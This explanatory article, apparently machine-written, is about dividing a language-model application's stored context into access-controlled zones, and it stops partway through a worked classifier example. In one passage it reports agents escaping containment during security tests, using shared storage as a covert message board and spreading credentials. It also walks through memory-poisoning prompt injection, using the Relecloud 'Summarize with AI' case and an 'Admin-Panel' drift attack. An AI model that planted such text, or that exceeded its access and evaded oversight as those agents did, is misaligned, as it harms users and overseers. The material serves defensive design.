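# Zone-based access control for stored context in language-model systems

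## What a zoned context store is and where the idea comes from

A zoned context store keeps information for a language-model application between requests and divides it into zones. The information includes conversation history, facts about the user, documents and results from software tools. Each zone has a stated purpose and rules on who may read it, who may write to it and what may pass from it to other zones. Much of the thinking behind such rules is old and comes from military computing, where one machine had to hold both secret and public files, but applying it to a model's conversation history is recent. Schwarz (2025) proposed this in *Countermind* as "semantic zoning", part of a larger security design that has not been implemented.

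### How an application assembles a prompt

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Its context window is the text it can use when it produces an answer. The context store is everything the application keeps outside the model and may later put into that window, and each stored piece is an item. An assistant appears to remember its user because ordinary program code copies items from the store into the window before each call.

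Suppose a user mentions in March that they are vegetarian. The application extracts that fact and saves it. In April the user asks for a dinner recipe, and the application collects its standing instructions, the latest messages, the saved facts, any document passages or tool results that seem useful and the new question, joins them into one text and sends it to the model. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the simplest version as

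p = [M ‖ q],

where q is the user's question, M is the full set of saved memories and the bars mean that the application places one text after the other. They report that commercial assistants have been moving towards this design, so that a remark about diet accompanies the user into conversations about tax returns and job interviews.

Other applications search the store and pass the model only the items that best match the question. This saves space, but as Liu (2026) argues in *Authorization Before Context*, ranking by relevance does not account for who may see an item on the current turn. In both designs the store is a single pool, and any item in it can end up in any prompt.

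### Two kinds of harm

A user asks an assistant to write to a bank about a loan. The bank needs to know the user's income. The store also holds the user's medical history, from a conversation about a prescription months earlier, and the assistant includes it in the letter. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) uses this pair of facts to illustrate the difference between necessary and inappropriate sharing. The user disclosed both facts willingly, and the assistant had both for good reason, but it should not have carried the medical history from the prescription conversation into a letter to the bank.

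Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, from 2004, holds that information carries the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), those norms depend on the type of information, its sender, recipient and subject, and the principle under which it is shared, such as in confidence or by legal duty. Sharing information in a way that breaks these norms violates privacy, even if the information is no secret to the people who first heard it. The same paper compares assistant memory to "context collapse", the merging of previously separate audiences, but with assistant memory the collapse happens over time.

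Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, measured how often models make this mistake. They built ten synthetic users with an average of 147 personal attributes each and gave the models tasks such as writing to a landlord or a doctor, with all the memories placed before the task. For each task, they labelled some attributes as necessary and others as inappropriate. Their violation rate is the share of attributes that a model reveals at least once where it should not, across all tasks and five attempts at each. This rate ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, but GPT-4o also passed on only 43.9% of the facts that its tasks required.

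These are worst-case counts, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after forty, and 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. A single letter is therefore unlikely to leak any given fact, but the risk grows with use, and people repeatedly use an assistant that remembers them.

A misplaced fact can do damage without reaching a stranger. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether memories from one part of a user's life distort answers about another, a failure they call cross-domain leakage. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. The worst pairing was memories about education with medical questions. The median describes hard cases, because the researchers searched for combinations that cause models to fail and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers went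 wrong. The wide range also matters to designers, because the same undivided store is far riskier with one model than with another.

The other harm comes from outside the store. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. An attacker can type the text directly or, in indirect injection, hide it in a web page or document that the model will later process. In an application without memory, the effect ends with the conversation, but a context store can carry it into later ones.

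Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The button opens the assistant with a prefilled prompt containing an instruction to remember Relecloud, a fictitious cloud provider, as the best choice for enterprise investments. Weeks later the finance chief asks the assistant to compare providers. It recommends Relecloud, and the company signs a contract worth millions.

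The company and the contract are invented, but the technique is in use. Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this sort from 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves. These were attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviours that others had reported.

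In both the loan letter and the Relecloud case, the application had no basis for refusing. Nothing attached to the medical history limited it to medical purposes, and nothing in the saved recommendation showed that it came from a stranger's link.

### Semantic zoning in Countermind

Schwarz, an independent researcher, treats the conversation history as a weak point. Countermind also covers much more, including authenticating incoming requests, inspecting images and steering the model's internal activity. The part on stored context is a few paragraphs long and describes three measures.

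Semantic zoning replaces the single block of history with zones, each with "a clear purpose and its own set of access rights". Casual conversation goes into a zone called DIALOG.SMALLTALK, which has very limited rights. Code that the user wants examined goes into TECH.CODE.ANALYSIS. Information may not leak from one zone to another, or influence processing there, unless a policy explicitly authorises it. Elsewhere Schwarz adds a zone called RAG.RetrievedData for passages fetched from outside documents. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of looking up documents and adding them to the prompt. This zone is read-only, which here means that the model may draw on the passages for facts but may not treat anything in them as an instruction.

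The Context-Delta Sentinel tracks how the associations of persistent terms change over a conversation. In Schwarz's example, an attacker repeatedly mentions an "Admin-Panel", each time linking it more closely to privileged system commands, until the harmless term can be used to refer to them. The monitor would raise an alarm and could reset the term to its original meaning. It is meant to catch attacks in which no single message looks suspicious. Schwarz does not specify how to measure a term's associations or how much drift should trigger the alarm, and terms also shift in meaning for innocent reasons in any long technical conversation.

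Versioned context works like programmers' version-control systems. Each update creates a new version instead of overwriting the old one. The model works only from the latest version that has passed validation, so a poisoned update cannot influence later updates unless it passes too. The protection therefore depends on the validation step, but Schwarz does not specify what that step checks. A sentence recommending Relecloud contains no suspicious code and could well pass. If it did, someone who later discovered it could still return to a clean version.

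Schwarz reports no implementation and no measurements. The evaluation section describes tests that nobody had yet run, and its tables list "expected outcomes". In one table, long-term context poisoning succeeds 55% of the time against standard safeguards and less than 5% of the time against Countermind, but both numbers are illustrations. The paper's mentions of "our prototype" and "preliminary profiling" seem to conflict with this, but Schwarz gives no data for either and lists a proof of concept as future work.

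The design also lacks a syntax for the rules between zones. Its CROSS right and sample policy file belong to a separate mechanism that governs "semantic clusters" rather than zones. These clusters are regions of the model's internal activity and hold no stored text. Schwarz relies on the same mechanism to keep RAG.RetrievedData read-only, but concedes that finding such clusters inside a model is a complex research problem. An engineer who wants to build zones today needs a definition that ordinary program code can enforce.

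### A working definition of a zone

A zone can be written as four parts:

Z = (P, R, W, O).

P is the purpose for which the zone holds its items. R is the set of readers, and W is the set of writers. Readers and writers may be people but are more often tasks, which are runs of the model or other programs on someone's behalf. O lists the permitted outflows, each with a destination and the form in which information may go there. The destination may be another zone or something outside the store, such as an email.

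A policy checker, which is ordinary program code outside the model, applies the definition. It lets task t move information from zone A to zone B in a given form only if t belongs to A's readers, t belongs to B's writers, and A's outflow list has an entry for B in that form. Either zone's rules can therefore block a move. The table gives example entries for the four parts of each zone that Schwarz names; these entries do not come from Countermind.

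| Zone | Purpose | Readers | Writers | Permitted outflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIALOG.SMALLTALK | Continuity in casual conversation | Casual-chat tasks for the same user | The same user | None |
| TECH.CODE.ANALYSIS | Examination of submitted code | Code-review tasks | The user and the review tools | Findings, to a project report |
| RAG.RetrievedData | Outside passages for answering questions | Question-answering tasks | The retrieval program | Facts with their source, to the reply |

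With such definitions, the checker can stop the bank letter, because a zone for health matters would have no outflow to banks. The Relecloud case is harder because the planted instruction arrived through the box where the user types. A zone for the user's lasting preferences might accept writes only from the user, but that rule works only if the application also records provenance, meaning who or what an item came from, and detects that a link filled in the text.

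Purpose is one of several bases for dividing a store into zones. Liu divides it by audience, and many products divide it by user or session. The four parts stay the same whichever basis a designer picks.

### Who may open an item, and where its content may go

The sets R and W specify who may open or change an item, which is access control, while the list O specifies where the content may travel afterwards, which is information flow control. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology separates the two in its catalogue of security controls. It describes flow control as regulating where information can travel, "in contrast to who is allowed to access the information" (as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*).

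The difference is hard to ignore with a language model. For example, an assistant might have permission to read its user's medical notes and to send email, both of which are reasonable. If it paraphrases the notes and emails the result to the user's landlord, each action passes its permission check, and a search for copied text finds nothing.

The catalogue's examples are mostly checks at a boundary, such as keeping export-controlled data from crossing the internet unencrypted. Researchers often use "information flow control" to mean stricter enforcement that follows information through processing, so that an output inherits the restrictions on its inputs. Only this stricter kind would catch the email. A cross-zone flow in this sense is any use of one zone's information in another, whether by copy, summary, reference or influence on an action.

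In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer precisely defined the idea behind Schwarz's ban on unauthorised influence, calling it noninterference. Their definition divides a system's inputs and outputs into high (sensitive) and low (open to everyone). The system has the property if the same low inputs always produce the same low outputs, whatever the high inputs are. This is a strict standard for zones. A code review would have to come out the same whether the small-talk zone was empty or full, so even a change of tone or a different choice of example would count as a breach.

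### Levels, trust and compartments

Two models from the 1970s supply the basic rules for controlling flow with labels. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula devised theirs for the US Department of Defense, and it protects confidentiality, meaning that information does not reach those who should not have it. Every file has a level of secrecy and every user or program a clearance. Write L(s) for the clearance of a program s and L(o) for the level of a file o. Then

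s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o), and s may write to o only if L(s) ≤ L(o).

The short form is "no read up, no write down". The ban on writing down closes the gap in the email example. A task cleared to read salary records may not post to a notice board that the whole company can see, however harmless the post appears, because it could contain salary figures. Both rules are simple access checks, and together they force information to flow in only one direction. Offices need to publish things, so the model exempts certain "trusted subjects" from the ban on writing down.

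Kenneth Biba's model protects integrity, meaning that unreliable sources do not corrupt reliable information. It turns the rules around. With I for the level of trustworthiness,

s may read o only if I(s) ≤ I(o), and s may write to o only if I(s) ≥ I(o).

A task that maintains a company's list of approved suppliers is not allowed to read web pages of unknown origin, and a task that reads such pages is not allowed to write to the list. These rules would have prevented the advertisement for Relecloud from becoming a standing recommendation.

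A store needs to protect both confidentiality and integrity, because protecting one does not ensure the other. The web page is public, so Bell and LaPadula's rules let even the most secret task read it. Liu's system, a current design, has the same gap. It labels each item with the audience present when the item was recorded, and adds the item to a prompt only if everyone now present was in that audience. Planted text therefore cannot spread to new people, but it can still mislead those in the original conversation, including the assistant's owner. Liu therefore describes the guarantee as confidentiality, not integrity.

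Levels form a ladder, and most zones do not. Government secrecy had to deal with this early on and added compartments, which limit information to those who need it for a particular job. During the Second World War a document marked "Top Secret Ultra" was closed to a reader with Top Secret clearance who had not been admitted to Ultra. A full label is then a pair (L, C) of a level and a set of compartments, and a reader with clearance (L₁, C₁) may open a document marked (L₂, C₂) only if

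L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

The reader must have a high enough clearance level and access to every compartment on the document. With compartments, it is possible that neither of two labels includes the other, which cannot happen when labels are ranked by level alone.

A doctor needs a person's medical history, and a loan officer needs their income. If a designer ranked the two on a single scale, anyone cleared for the higher would automatically see the lower. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) draws the same lesson from contextual integrity, under which the appropriate flow of information depends on role, purpose and norms rather than a simple split between public and private. Zones defined by purpose are in effect compartments. Trustworthiness is easier to rank, since most designers would put an instruction that the user typed above a colleague's email, and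 the email above an unknown web page. A workable label may well need both compartments for confidentiality and a short ranking for trust.

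## Choosing the zones: by purpose, audience, source or role

A designer can divide a context store into zones by purpose, audience, source or the reader's role. For example, if an accountant outside a company emails its office manager about one employee's pay rise, the company's assistant could file the email with other payroll matters, with other items that only these two people have seen, with other mail from outside the company, or with the data that its wage-calculating component reads. Each method prevents different mistakes, and designers often combine them.

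### Purpose and secrecy

Ranking items by secrecy works as poorly for salaries as for medical histories. People do not ask even friendly coworkers what they earn, as Nissenbaum notes in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), yet the tax office demands the figure and landlords expect details of a tenant's finances. Under contextual integrity, reporting a salary on a tax return does not reduce the employee's privacy, because that flow of information is appropriate.

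In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum treats a social context's aims and purposes as its essence, and admits she gave them too little emphasis before. That is the main theoretical reason to draw zones by purpose. Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, which criticizes her theory, describes it as perhaps the dominant account of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

Data-protection law has a similar rule, called purpose limitation. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), organisations must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. A new use can still be lawful, for example if the person consents to it, according to the UK regulator's guidance, ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*.

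This rule is hard to apply to an assistant's memory because one store serves many activities. The Spanish regulator's guidance, AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, lists new purposes among the problems that AI agents may bring. A legal summary of that guidance, Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, warns of "purpose drift" when one agent serves several processing activities, and links that risk to the need for separation. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes separate stores for entertainment, finance and health, with explicit consent for any reuse across them. Under this untested proposal, someone's entertainment browsing could not influence a credit or job offer without their agreement.

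A zone defined by purpose can also be too broad to protect the user. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) invent the case of X, a cancer survivor whose country's law lets survivors withhold a past diagnosis from insurers. X tells a chatbot about their fear that the cancer will return. Later X asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire, and it drafts answers that omit the cancer but mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software rates X as a higher risk. Both conversations concern health, so a single health zone would have let the information pass between them.

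The two conversations differed in their recipient. KC and colleagues argue more generally that the legal idea of purpose does not fully cover the actors, information types and conditions of sharing that contextual integrity takes into account. The zone definition Z = (P, R, W, O) can represent most of these. W covers senders, R and O cover recipients, and the permitted form of each outflow can express a condition such as "totals only". The type of information and the person it concerns must be recorded on the item's label.

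Nissenbaum also warns against thinking of contexts as places. A hospital does not by itself define the context of healthcare. Similarly, a chat thread does not define a purpose, because a user can move from debugging to salaries within a minute. Some data, such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates, has no obvious purpose or meaning, so privacy norms do not apply to it until someone draws an inference from it. Raw tool results pose the same problem for a designer who sorts everything by purpose.

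### Purpose trees

In *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, the database researchers Byun, Bertino and Li (2005) worked out how a program could check purposes. They arrange an organisation's purposes in a tree, from general to specific. In their example, General-Purpose is at the top, and the branches below it include Admin and Marketing. Admin contains Profiling and Analysis. Marketing divides into Direct and Third-Party. Direct includes D-Email and D-Phone, for marketing by email and phone, and D-Email includes Special-Offers and Service-Updates.

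Each piece of data carries an intended purpose, which consists of a set A of allowed purposes and a set X of prohibited ones. Each request carries an access purpose, the reason for wanting the data now. Permission passes down the tree, so data that is open to Marketing is open to everything beneath it. A prohibition spreads both down and up, and it overrides any permission. In the journal version, Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, define the purposes that may use the data as, in slightly simplified notation,

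A↓ − X↕,

where A↓ is A together with everything below it, and X↕ is X together with everything above and below it. A request succeeds only if its access purpose is in the resulting set.

Suppose a customer's record allows Admin and Direct but prohibits D-Email. The permission covers Admin, Profiling, Analysis, Direct, D-Email, D-Phone, Special-Offers and Service-Updates. The prohibition rules out D-Email, its subdivisions Special-Offers and Service-Updates, and the broader purposes above it, which are Direct, Marketing and General-Purpose. Admin, Profiling, Analysis and D-Phone remain. (The article's printed answer omits D-Phone, but its definition includes it.) The company may therefore phone the customer, but it must give D-Phone as its purpose. A request that gives Direct fails, because direct marketing includes email.

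Finding out the true access purpose is harder. Byun and Li describe three methods:

- The requester states the purpose, which requires complete trust in the requester.
- The organisation registers each application with a purpose, which does not suit complex applications that serve several.
- The system infers the purpose from circumstances, such as a shipping clerk looking up an address during business hours, which is difficult to do accurately.

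One approach uses the purpose the requester states but checks it against the requester's role. Roles can have conditions. For example, a system could let only the email-marketing staff who handle service updates claim a particular purpose, and only between nine and five.

In an assistant, the model should not be the one to state the purpose, since a prompt injection could change its answer. Ordinary code can instead register a purpose for each kind of task, so that a payroll task has the purpose of payroll regardless of the text the model reads. Registration does not suit applications with many purposes, such as a general chat assistant, so the designer must first break the assistant's work into narrower tasks. The tree also enforces nothing once a request succeeds. Byun and Li set information flow aside, so their method supplies a zone's P and much of its R, but not its outflow list O.

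### Audience

Zones by audience keep one person's information from another. Liu's design admits an item only if everyone now present was in its original audience, so the assistant can draw on a group discussion when it later talks to one member, but cannot bring that member's private remarks into the group. With only the owner present, it may recall everything. This works well against gossip but does not keep the medical history out of the bank letter, because the owner was in the audience for both that and the income.

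Most products divide stored context by audience or by how long it should last. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes several such products. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, keeps the state of each conversation thread separate from a store that spans threads. Mem0, a memory system, has layers for a conversation, a session, a user and an organisation. OpenAI's Conversations API saves a conversation as an object that an application can reopen in another session or on another device.

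Coding agents use plain files to scope information by project. AGENTS.md gives an agent a repository's build commands and conventions. Claude Code reads instructions that people have written in CLAUDE.md and also keeps its own notes. AAIF recommends clearly distinguishing human-written instructions from an agent's notes, so that the agent's inferences are not treated as rules approved by the project's maintainers.

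Other frameworks, including Zep and Letta, separate memory by user, agent, session or namespace (a named partition of the store). According to Liu, the self-hosted personal assistants OpenClaw and Hermes Agent control who may talk to them but use one global memory for all conversations.

None of these scopes separates the facts that suit a task from the user's other facts. *HEAMS* (2026) tested memory systems on 729 tasks, each with some facts that the answer could use and others that it should leave out. Mem0 leaked 50.2% of the disallowed facts and Letta 45.5%, compared with 50.8% for a model with the information in its context window. A third system, MilaMem, leaked 35.3%, or 16.7% when it was set to recall only what the task needed. That restriction works much like a purpose check, but it also lowered the share of allowed facts in the answers from 63.1% to 57.5%.

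Separating agents matters too, because agents can use a common store in ways that nobody planned. KC and colleagues recount an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their containment during internal cybersecurity tests. Some left notes in shared file storage, and agents working on other tasks found them, although no one had designed or authorised that access. The agents came to use the storage as a message board, and exposed credentials spread through it. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents in which memory is private to each agent by default, sharing requires an explicit decision, and highly sensitive items are never shared automatically.

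*PiSAs* (2026) gives some support for that default. In its simulations of agents acting for several users, information became visible where it should not have been in 10.1% of cases with private memory and 36.5% with mixed private and shared memory.

Agents that never share, however, keep repeating one another's mistakes. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore divide memory into four layers:

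- Agent-local memory holds the habits and constraints that make one agent useful in a different way from another. It is private by default.
- Shared institutional memory holds decisions and lessons for all agents. An entry needs evidence and approval.
- Archive memory holds old research and records, which agents may retrieve without anyone having approved each document.
- Project-continuity memory holds the state of current work and is often temporary.

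The layers differ in audience and in how much checking an item needs before it can influence others. If the archive and the institutional layer were merged, someone would have to approve every old document, or unapproved ones would count as settled lessons. In the system that Cuadros and colleagues ran, an early memory file with no approval step collected three false entries, all plausible enough to last until an audit. The researchers present records from this one system as illustrations, not as a controlled comparison.

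### Source and trust

The advertisement for Relecloud would fit into a zone for purchasing decisions, and its audience would be the finance chief alone, so only its source reveals that it is an advertisement. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) explains that filters that examine the wording have little to detect, since a false claim need not contain any instruction. Several web pages that paraphrase the claim can even make it look like the majority view.

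*PerMIT* (2026) uses a simple division by source, which separates a protected model that plans and uses tools from untrusted memory. A second model without tools reads that memory and retrieves what is relevant. This limits what planted text can do directly, but such a coarse division can also shut out correct documentation for a programming library because it comes from an unknown website, or let in a false rumour because a trusted colleague forwarded it. Source is therefore a better guide to what an item should be allowed to influence than to what it is about.

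### The role of the reader

Some systems divide information by which component needs it. RegenHarness is control software for robots that carry out long tasks, such as inspecting a warehouse and reporting back. Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *RegenHarness*, give each of its components a different view of the same stored state:

- The planner sees the original goal, the steps still open, accepted progress and a history of failures.
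- The skill, a bounded operation such as driving to a named place, sees its current subgoal, its targets, recent observations and a few verified examples.
- The verifier sees the conditions for success, evidence from before and after the action, and facts already accepted. It does not see the planner's own conclusions.
- The recovery component sees what failed, what the robot has already tried, and which alternatives and how many attempts remain.

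If the planner writes that the robot has grasped a cup, the skill can read this as an intention, but the verifier cannot use it as evidence. The aim is to stop the system from confirming its own claims, not to keep the planner's opinion secret, since leaking it would harm nobody. Software selects each view from a common, versioned memory, so these zones consist almost entirely of rules about what each component can read.

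A verifier can be given too little information as well as too much. When Wang and colleagues' robot ran a circuit that ended where it began, it started about 0.23 m from its goal, already within the 0.40 m that counted as arrival. A verifier that received only the robot's position would have marked the circuit complete before the robot moved. The deployed supervisor avoided this by also recording that the robot had left. The trials show the whole system working on a real four-legged robot, but they do not compare it with a system whose verifier has access to everything.

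### How the schemes compare

Some zones in the literature carry no access rights. *Context Cartography* (Wu and Gartner, 2026) borrows three such zones from strategy games. Black fog is information that the system has not yet observed, gray fog is stored memory, and the visible field is the text that the model can currently use. A search brings an item out of black fog, retrieval loads it into the visible field, summarising or archiving sends it back to gray fog, and expiry returns it to black fog. The scheme addresses problems such as stale memories and overloaded context windows.

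A salary record thus changes zone each time the model loads it, even though the same people are allowed to see it. One kind of zone depends on whether the model has loaded an item and the other on who may see it, and an application can use both. A policy checker would consult an item's access rules when the item is retrieved from gray fog into the visible field.

| Scheme | Basis of division | Zones | Main problem it addresses |
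|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* | Purpose | Entertainment, finance, health | Reuse of personal history in unrelated decisions |
| Byun and Li | Purpose | A tree of purposes | Use of data for reasons its subject did not accept |
| Liu | Audience | One for each set of people present | Private remarks reaching a wider group |
| Mem0, as described by AAIF | Audience and lifetime | Conversation, session, user, organisation | Temporary context mixing with lasting facts |
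| Cuadros and colleagues | Audience and amount of checking | Agent-local, institutional, archive, project continuity | Errors and temporary notes becoming shared lessons |
| *PerMIT* | Source | Protected side, untrusted memory | Planted text steering an agent |
| Wang and colleagues | Role of the reader | Planner, skill, verifier, recovery | A system confirming its own claims |
| Wu and Gartner | Current visibility | Black fog, gray fog, visible field | Stale or overloaded context; no access rights |

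A policy checker can apply several of these tests at once. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) lets an agent g, working for user u, read a document d only if

κ(d) ≤ C, u ∈ ACL(d), scope(d) ∩ Θ(g) ≠ ∅ and purpose(c) ∈ Π.

The rule grants access only if the document's classification κ(d) does not exceed a ceiling C, the user is on the document's access list, the document's business scope overlaps with the agent's, and the purpose of the current request c is on an approved list Π. Unlike a purpose tree, the rule does not assign a purpose to each document, so any approved purpose opens every document that meets the other three conditions. A designer who wants purpose to separate payroll from code review would have to label the documents by purpose as well.

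### How many zones to have

A designer with n zones has to decide whether information may flow from each zone to each of the others, which makes n(n − 1) decisions. Each direction counts separately, because letting web material into a code review is a different decision from letting code out to the web. Four zones require 12 decisions, twenty require 380, and a twenty-first adds 40 more.

Refusing every flow by default makes this manageable, because the designer writes down only the exceptions. Someone still has to notice which exceptions people need, and each can depend on the form of the information. For example, a rule might allow a monthly salary total through but not individual salaries. Arranging purposes in a tree helps with access rules, because a new purpose inherits the permissions of the branch above it.

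The main burden is on the people who write and maintain the rules, and computing time is a minor concern by comparison. When Byun and Li enlarged their tree from 5 purposes to 14, query times on a table of 100,000 rows hardly changed.

A workable test for splitting a zone is whether two items in it should have different readers, writers or outflows. By this test, the health zone in the insurance case should be split, because answers meant for the questionnaire should go to an insurer but notes from a support conversation should not. If two zones have the same readers, writers and outflows, and nobody expects that to change, the designer can merge them. Small exceptions do not always need a new zone. *AgentKernel* attaches restrictions to individual items, so that one sensitive message does not restrict an entire session.

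### A four-zone assistant

A small software firm has an assistant that chats with staff, helps developers, prepares the payroll and looks things up online. Its store has four zones. CHAT, CODE and PAYROLL are defined by purpose, while WEB is defined by source, because strangers wrote everything in it. Tasks and programs read from and write to the zones on behalf of particular people.

| Zone | Purpose | Readers | Writers |
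|---|---|---|---|
| CHAT | Everyday conversation with staff | Chat tasks, for the person whose conversation it is | Chat tasks for the same person; research tasks; payroll tasks |
| CODE | Writing and reviewing the firm's software | Coding tasks, for developers | Coding tasks, for developers |
| PAYROLL | Calculating and paying wages | Payroll tasks, for the office manager | Payroll tasks, for the office manager; the accounting program |
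| WEB | Outside material for answering questions | Research tasks, for any member of staff; coding tasks | The program that fetches web pages |

CHAT also needs an audience rule. All staff use it for the same purpose, but employees are not allowed to read each other's conversations, so every item there must record whose conversation it came from.

The table already rules out nine of the 12 possible flows between zones, because a task can carry information from one zone to another only if it may read the first and write to the second. Three flows meet that condition. Research tasks can take web material to CHAT, coding tasks can take it to CODE, and payroll tasks can send staff a message in CHAT, such as a notice that their payslip is ready. The outflow lists start empty, so these three flows are also blocked until the firm adds an entry for each.

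No chain of permitted steps leads from WEB to PAYROLL, so a planted web page cannot reach the wage records through the store. CHAT is more exposed because, if the firm opens all three flows, an employee's chat zone can hold both text from strangers and details of that employee's pay, and a chat task may load both into the same context window.

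## Assigning each item to a zone when it is stored

The four-zone assistant's rules work only if each item is in the right zone. If the application files a salary under CODE, every developer can access it, and later checks will not detect the error because the policy checker relies on the label. The application therefore has to choose the zone when it saves the item, while the text's source is still available.

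### A write, step by step

Suppose the firm's outside accountant emails the office manager that one employee's pay will rise in January. The office manager opens the email in the assistant and asks it to record the change. The model can draft the item, but ordinary program code should carry out the write:

1. Authenticate the writer. The code takes the person and the task from the login session, never from the text. Here the writer is a payroll task working for the office manager.
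2. Establish the source. The office manager asked for the write, but the facts came from the accountant, so the source is an outside email.
3. Choose the zone. A payroll task is saving a pay change, so the code picks PAYROLL.
4. Attach the label, which holds the zone, the permitted purposes and readers, and how far to trust the item.
5. Check the write rule. The policy checker confirms that payroll tasks for the office manager are among PAYROLL's writers. A move from another zone would also need that zone's permission.
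6. Record provenance, including which email the fact came from and that a model extracted it.
7. Commit. The store saves the content, label and provenance in one operation, so that no item can exist without its label.

Zep's *Memory security best practices*, guidance for users of a commercial memory service, similarly recommends that applications take a user's identity from authenticated state, attach the source and review status to each write, and give the model a few specific write operations instead of free access to the store.

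*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways a write can begin other than a user's request. A standing instruction may tell the model to save whatever seems relevant, the application may summarise a long conversation into memory, or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In all three cases the model decides what to keep, and typically nothing checks the decision before storage. These writes need the same seven steps as those a user requests.

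*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, also recommends quarantining new records until a validation step has checked who authorised them and where they came from. This is rare in practice. Of the 435 works in the survey, 200 deal with writing to memory and 87 with validation, most of them only indirectly.

### A complete stored record

Ding and colleagues give each record eight fields. Besides the content and a timestamp, these cover what authorises the record, who may use it and for what, whether it can change, where it came from, which decisions it has influenced, and whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. Most memory systems explicitly store only the content. The pay rise could look like this:

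| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Item | PAY-2041, version 1 | The store |
| Content | Monthly pay of employee 114 rises from €3,200 to €3,400 on 1 January 2027 | The model's reading of the email |
| Zone | PAYROLL | The type of task |
| Permitted purposes | Calculating and paying wages | The zone's definition |
| Permitted readers | Payroll tasks for the office manager | The zone's definition |
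| Type and subject | Salary; employee 114 | The model, checked against the staff list |
| Trustworthiness | Outside email, unconfirmed | The source |
| Permitted use | Evidence, never an instruction | The source |
| Writer | Payroll task 88, for the office manager | The login session |
| Provenance | Email 5531 from the accountant; extracted by a model | The mail system and the write program |
| Changes | New versions only, no overwriting | The zone's definition |
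| Used in | Nothing yet | Later payroll tasks |
| Status | In quarantine | The write program |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 10:14 | The system clock |

The record lists the writer and the source in separate rows. The application in the Relecloud case did not distinguish between the two. The item stays in quarantine until the office manager confirms the figure, for example by checking it against a signed pay agreement.

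### By channel, by declaration or by classifier

The pay rise was easy to assign to a zone because it came through a payroll task. When an item's channel is enough to determine its zone, code can assign the zone without reading the text, so nothing in the text can change the result. For example, everything from the accounting program goes to PAYROLL, and every fetched web page goes to WEB. This method fails for channels with mixed content, such as email and the chat box.

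A writer can instead declare the zone. People often know things that the channel does not reveal, such as that a remark is confidential, but they also forget to say so. A model's declaration is less reliable still, given the risk of prompt injection, and Zep tells developers to work out security labels in application code and not to accept them from the model. A cautious compromise is to let a declaration narrow access but never widen it:

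readers of the item = readers allowed by the channel ∩ readers allowed by the declaration.

The third option is a classifier, a program that reads the content and predicts which zone it belongs in. It can sort a mixed channel without any effort from the user, but it makes mistakes.

Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, chose this option for a memory system that many users and agents share, partly to spare people the work of tagging. A language model splits each message into separate facts, and a prompt then has the model label each fact private or public. The prompt treats team deadlines and announcements as signs of public information, and health, finances and personal preferences as signs of private information. A user u may read a memory m only if

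m is public, or m is private and u owns it.

The search index enforces zone labels, so memories labeled as private to one user never appear in another user's results. The system predicts each item's label only once, when it stores the item. If the prediction is wrong, the index still enforces the wrong label.

To test the system, Johnson and colleagues built a set of 672 simulated messages from 93 users, covering coding, customer support, education and travel. GPT-4o wrote the messages and people checked them. Across five models, the share of correct labels ranged from 89.5% for Llama 3.3 to 96.0% for GPT-5.4. Three models made no errors on travel, but none exceeded 94% on coding.

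Deciding what to do with a message was harder than labelling it. GPT-5.4-mini did best at choosing whether to create, read, update or delete a memory, matching the reference answers exactly 58.8% of the time. The paper's summary puts this figure beside the 96.0%, but that result came from GPT-5.4, which scored only 52.7% at choosing operations.

The label scores also combine two errors with very different consequences, which Johnson and colleagues do not report separately. Labeling a private fact public exposes it to every user, while labeling a public fact private only withholds it from other users. About 73% of the 205 distinct memories in the test set are private, so a program that marked everything private would label that share correctly and expose no private facts.

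### What a small error rate does to a small zone

The balance between the two errors matters even more when one zone is much smaller than the others. Suppose the firm's assistant stores 10,000 items, of which 200 belong in PAYROLL. To use invented rates, a classifier catches 95% of the PAYROLL items and wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

| | Filed in PAYROLL | Filed elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
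| Belongs in PAYROLL | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Belongs elsewhere | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 484 | 9,516 | 10,000 |

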